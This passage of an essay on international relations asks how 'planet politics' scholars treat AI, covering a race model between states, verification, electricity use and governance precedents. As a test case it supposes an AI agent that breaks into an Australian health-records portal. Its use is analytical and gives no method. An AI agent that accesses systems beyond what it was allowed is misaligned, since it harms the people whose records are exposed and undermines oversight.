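| Carbon dioxide | Almost everyone | Cheap energy, in some places | Easily, from fuel statistics and satellites |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Military strength | Fairly easily, since tests and large plants are hard to hide |
| Solar geoengineering | States with suitable aircraft | Quick relief from heat | Easily, from the flights and the haze |
| Advanced AI | At first, a few companies | Profits and a possible lead over rivals | With difficulty, unless the company reports it |

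### What planetary thinkers say about AI

Dalby mentions AI only once in the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues, in a list of problems that global institutions have failed to deal with. The list also includes biodiversity, financial instability and economic inequality.

Katzenstein gives AI much more room, pairing it with global warming in a single chapter. He calls both products of "intravention", a word he uses for changing something from the inside. Someone who repairs a clock works on it from outside and can step away afterwards, but people who heat the atmosphere have to live in it. Similarly, people who fill the internet with machine-written text then learn from that text, and later models are trained on it. He argues that in both cases people cannot calculate the results the way insurers do for house fires, because some possible outcomes have never occurred and nobody has thought of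 them.

He is right that knowledge often comes after invention, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine. But the two cases are less alike than he suggests. Climate scientists disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but they can state a range and explain the physics behind it. Nobody has an equivalent range for AI. The chapter has also aged quickly. It describes language models as word predictors confined to well-defined problems, and many of its figures date from 2022 to 2024.

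Other planetary thinkers are more interested in what people can learn about the Earth from computers. The Berggruen Institute, where Blake and Gilman work, has promoted "planetary sapience", the idea that satellites, sensors and computer models have given people a way to know the planet as a whole, and that nobody could have discovered global warming without them. Rivalry between states helped to build these instruments, which made planetary thinking possible. Katzenstein, drawing on the political scientist Bentley Allan, notes that the American military paid for much of the early research in the 1950s and 1960s because it hoped to control the weather, and that this encouraged scientists to model the climate as a vast machine.

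AI might also help represent other species. Researchers using machine learning have identified 156 distinct patterns of clicks among sperm whales, though they do not yet know whether these are closer to language or to music. A translation would help a proxy who spoke for whales in one of Burke and Fishel's assemblies, but she would still have to decide how much shipping to give up for the whales' sake.

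In all of this, AI is an instrument for finding things out. Planetary thinkers have said much less about systems that act.

### The manifesto's argument applied to AI

A hypothetical case helps test the manifesto's premises on AI. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions, breaks into a health-records portal in Australia. An American company built the agent, and the Australian government learns of the breach only three months later. The direct harm is minor, but the case has some of the features that worry people about larger ones.

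Burke and colleagues start from the claim that human activity and nature form one system. Their argument applies to the breach even though that claim has little to do with it, since the breach changes no river or forest. The argument requires only that a decision in one country can harm people in another who had no say in it, which is clearly true here.

The claim that the worst dangers come from everyday business rather than from an enemy applies to about half of the problem with AI. In the example, no hostile government attacks Australia. But companies and governments are developing AI quickly partly because they expect to gain by going first, and that rivalry is much more like the nuclear arms race than like driving a car. Billions of people cause climate change, while a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the leading AI models. The standard that the manifesto applies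 to ozone would make AI a problem for ordinary treaties, because its causes are easy to locate, at least until so many people have copies of powerful models that the companies no longer matter.

The complaint that diplomacy gives every state a chance to cause delay is weaker for artificial intelligence, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers without the consent of the other 190 or so governments. The obstacle is that neither wants to fall behind. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other does. Now suppose both become convinced that any race carries a danger that lowers everyone's payoff by 2. Each would then hold back if it were sure the other would, since holding back together gives it 3 and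 racing alone gives it 2. But if its rival races, it does better to race too and get −1 than to hold back and get −2.

In this example, a shared belief about the danger changes the outcome more than a new council would, and a way to check on the rival helps second most. The diplomats of 1946 had the same two problems. Checking may be harder for AI than for CFCs. Scientists could detect the illegal CFCs from eastern China in the air, but the breach in the example would leave no trace in the air, and Australia would depend on the company to report it.

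The charge that IR scholars cannot see the danger hardly applies to AI. Realists study arms races, secrecy and mistrust, and they need no new view of nature to apply their theories to it. The manifesto's moral premise also helps little, since it concerns other species. It might even have the strange result of giving more power to AI companies, which already have plenty. Burke and colleagues want a politics that admits "humans, nonhumans and things", whether living or not. They were thinking of glaciers and oceans, but an AI system is also a thing that affects people, and Katzenstein takes seriously the possibility that machines may one day be conscious. If an AI system had a seat in an assembly, the company that built it would be the obvious candidate to speak for it.

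AI also lacks anything like a planetary boundary, since there was no AI in the Holocene from which to derive a safe level. The European Union's AI law applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but lawmakers chose that number as a convenient trigger, not because danger is known to rise at that point.

The boundary for synthetic chemicals, which is missing from the manifesto's list, offers a better precedent for AI. Earth system scientists could not find a safe quantity for hundreds of thousands of chemicals, so in 2023 they set the boundary at zero releases without adequate safety testing. A government could adopt the same rule for AI models without knowing exactly how dangerous they are. It would have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and a laboratory test might not reveal what an agent will do when it comes across a health portal.

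The manifesto's reasoning supports a much weaker conclusion about AI than about extinction or the climate. Australia can require companies to report breaches promptly and can shut out those that refuse. It has far less influence over how an American company trains its models, though it is exposed to the consequences. Robyn Eckersley proposes that states give a voice to foreigners whom their decisions put at risk, which fits this case better than an Earth System Council does.

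### Electricity and minerals

Planetary thinkers can most easily approach AI through the materials and energy it uses. Katzenstein quotes Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI, who insists that AI is a physical industry and part of "interconnected systems of extraction and power". Data centres need electricity and often water for cooling. Their chips and cables need copper, gallium and other metals, and nearly all the world's gallium comes from China. Burke and Fishel's argument that modern states depend on extraction could apply to all of this unchanged.

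AI's electricity use is easy to exaggerate. Katzenstein cites an International Energy Agency estimate that adding ChatGPT to all 9 billion daily web searches would use another 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, well under a thousandth of the world's electricity. That is about 3 watt-hours a search, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for roughly 18 minutes. The total used by data centres is more serious. In 2025 the agency estimated that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030, though not all of this is for AI. If coal supplied the whole increase, it would add roughly half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little under 1 per cent of current greenhouse gas emissions.

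That would be worth preventing, and the effects on a particular town's water or power supply can be much larger than the global share suggests. AI may also save some energy, for instance by finding more efficient routes for aircraft, but Katzenstein thinks it is too early to say whether such savings will offset what it uses. For planet politics, electricity use is the wrong measure because it doesn't show how dangerous an AI system is. An agent that breaks into a health portal may use no more power than one that books a train ticket, and running both on solar energy would make neither safer.

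### Whether the silence is justified

The manifesto does not discuss AI, which is easy to excuse because it was published more than six years before ChatGPT. Later writers have better reasons for leaving AI out. Seven planetary boundaries have already been crossed, and people are losing crops and homes to a warmer climate now, while the worst predictions about AI may never come true. A small group of scholars with little money can sensibly choose to work on the harm they can measure. Like Mitchell and Chaudhury, some also distrust talk of human extinction because it so often puts the fears of comfortable people first. Hobson and Corry add, as a further reason for caution, that rich individuals have paid for much of the research on existential risk.

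There is also a case for using "planetary" precisely. If it came to mean any large cross-border problem, it would be no more useful than "global", which Chakrabarty and his readers wanted to get away from.

These reasons would be more persuasive if planet politics had claimed to be only a theory of ecology. But Burke and colleagues call for a restructuring of international politics that can "assure the planet's survival", and they open with a nuclear weapon. Anyone who treats nuclear war as a warning about politics and physics needs a reason to ignore AI, which might warrant a similar warning. AI's data centres already add to the demand for electricity, and any effect it has on elections and scientific research will influence how governments deal with the climate.

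Timing is an even better reason to speak up. Dalby writes that climate change became so urgent because governments failed for decades to act on its long-term consequences. By the time they began to negotiate, economies ran on fossil fuels, and the owners of mines and oil wells could defend their interests. AI companies are now gaining a similar position as hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on their products. Rules that a government could impose on them fairly easily this year may be much harder to impose in 2040.
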